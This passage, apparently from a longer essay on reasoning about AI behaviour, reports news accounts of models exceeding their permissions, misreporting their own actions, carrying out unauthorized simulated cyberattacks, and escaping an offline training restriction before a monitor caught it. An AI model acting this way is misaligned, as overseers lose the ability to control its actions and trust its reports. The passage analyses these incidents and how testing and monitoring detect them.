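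According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and urged the companies to be more systematic in logging such cases and investigating the most serious ones. It particularly wants to know what "motives" lay behind the misbehavior and how training and deployment gave rise to them. An interpretivist has as much reason as a realist to ask this, because the behavior's origin affects when it is likely to recur. If it came from training that rewarded high scores however they were achieved, it should appear wherever there is a score to earn. If it came from instructions that agents gave each other, properly isolating the agents might be enough to prevent it.

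### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months after the attack, OpenAI found a problem that closely resembles a failure of the trait in the running example. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model, planned for release in October 2026, sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions. OpenAI shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done.

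The new version was less honest about its actions than the old one, so a prediction that it would be at least as honest would have failed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Training that rewards an agent for finishing hard tasks could easily weaken its tendency to stop and ask, which may explain the change. The published accounts don't establish that this happened here or mention whether OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model.

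OpenAI's own behavioral tests were enough to find the problem before release. Neither article gives a failure rate, so outsiders know that the model fell short of OpenAI's standard but not by how much.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. A tester who assumed that GPT-6 Astra would have the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol would have expected fewer than a quarter of the attacks that occurred. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra went ahead with the attack even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope.

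The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautions that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced the results. The direction of any influence is unclear. In the experiments on covert actions, models behaved better when they reasoned about being in a test. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified actions it recognized as out of scope by arguing that they were harmless, and a model that believes its targets are simulated has more reason to think its actions are harmless. Its rate against real targets could therefore be lower than 29.2 percent. Testers could learn more by varying how convincing the simulation is and measuring how the rate changes.

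On September 20, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The monitor didn't depend on a correct description of the model's character, or on anyone knowing what inside the model had produced the behavior.
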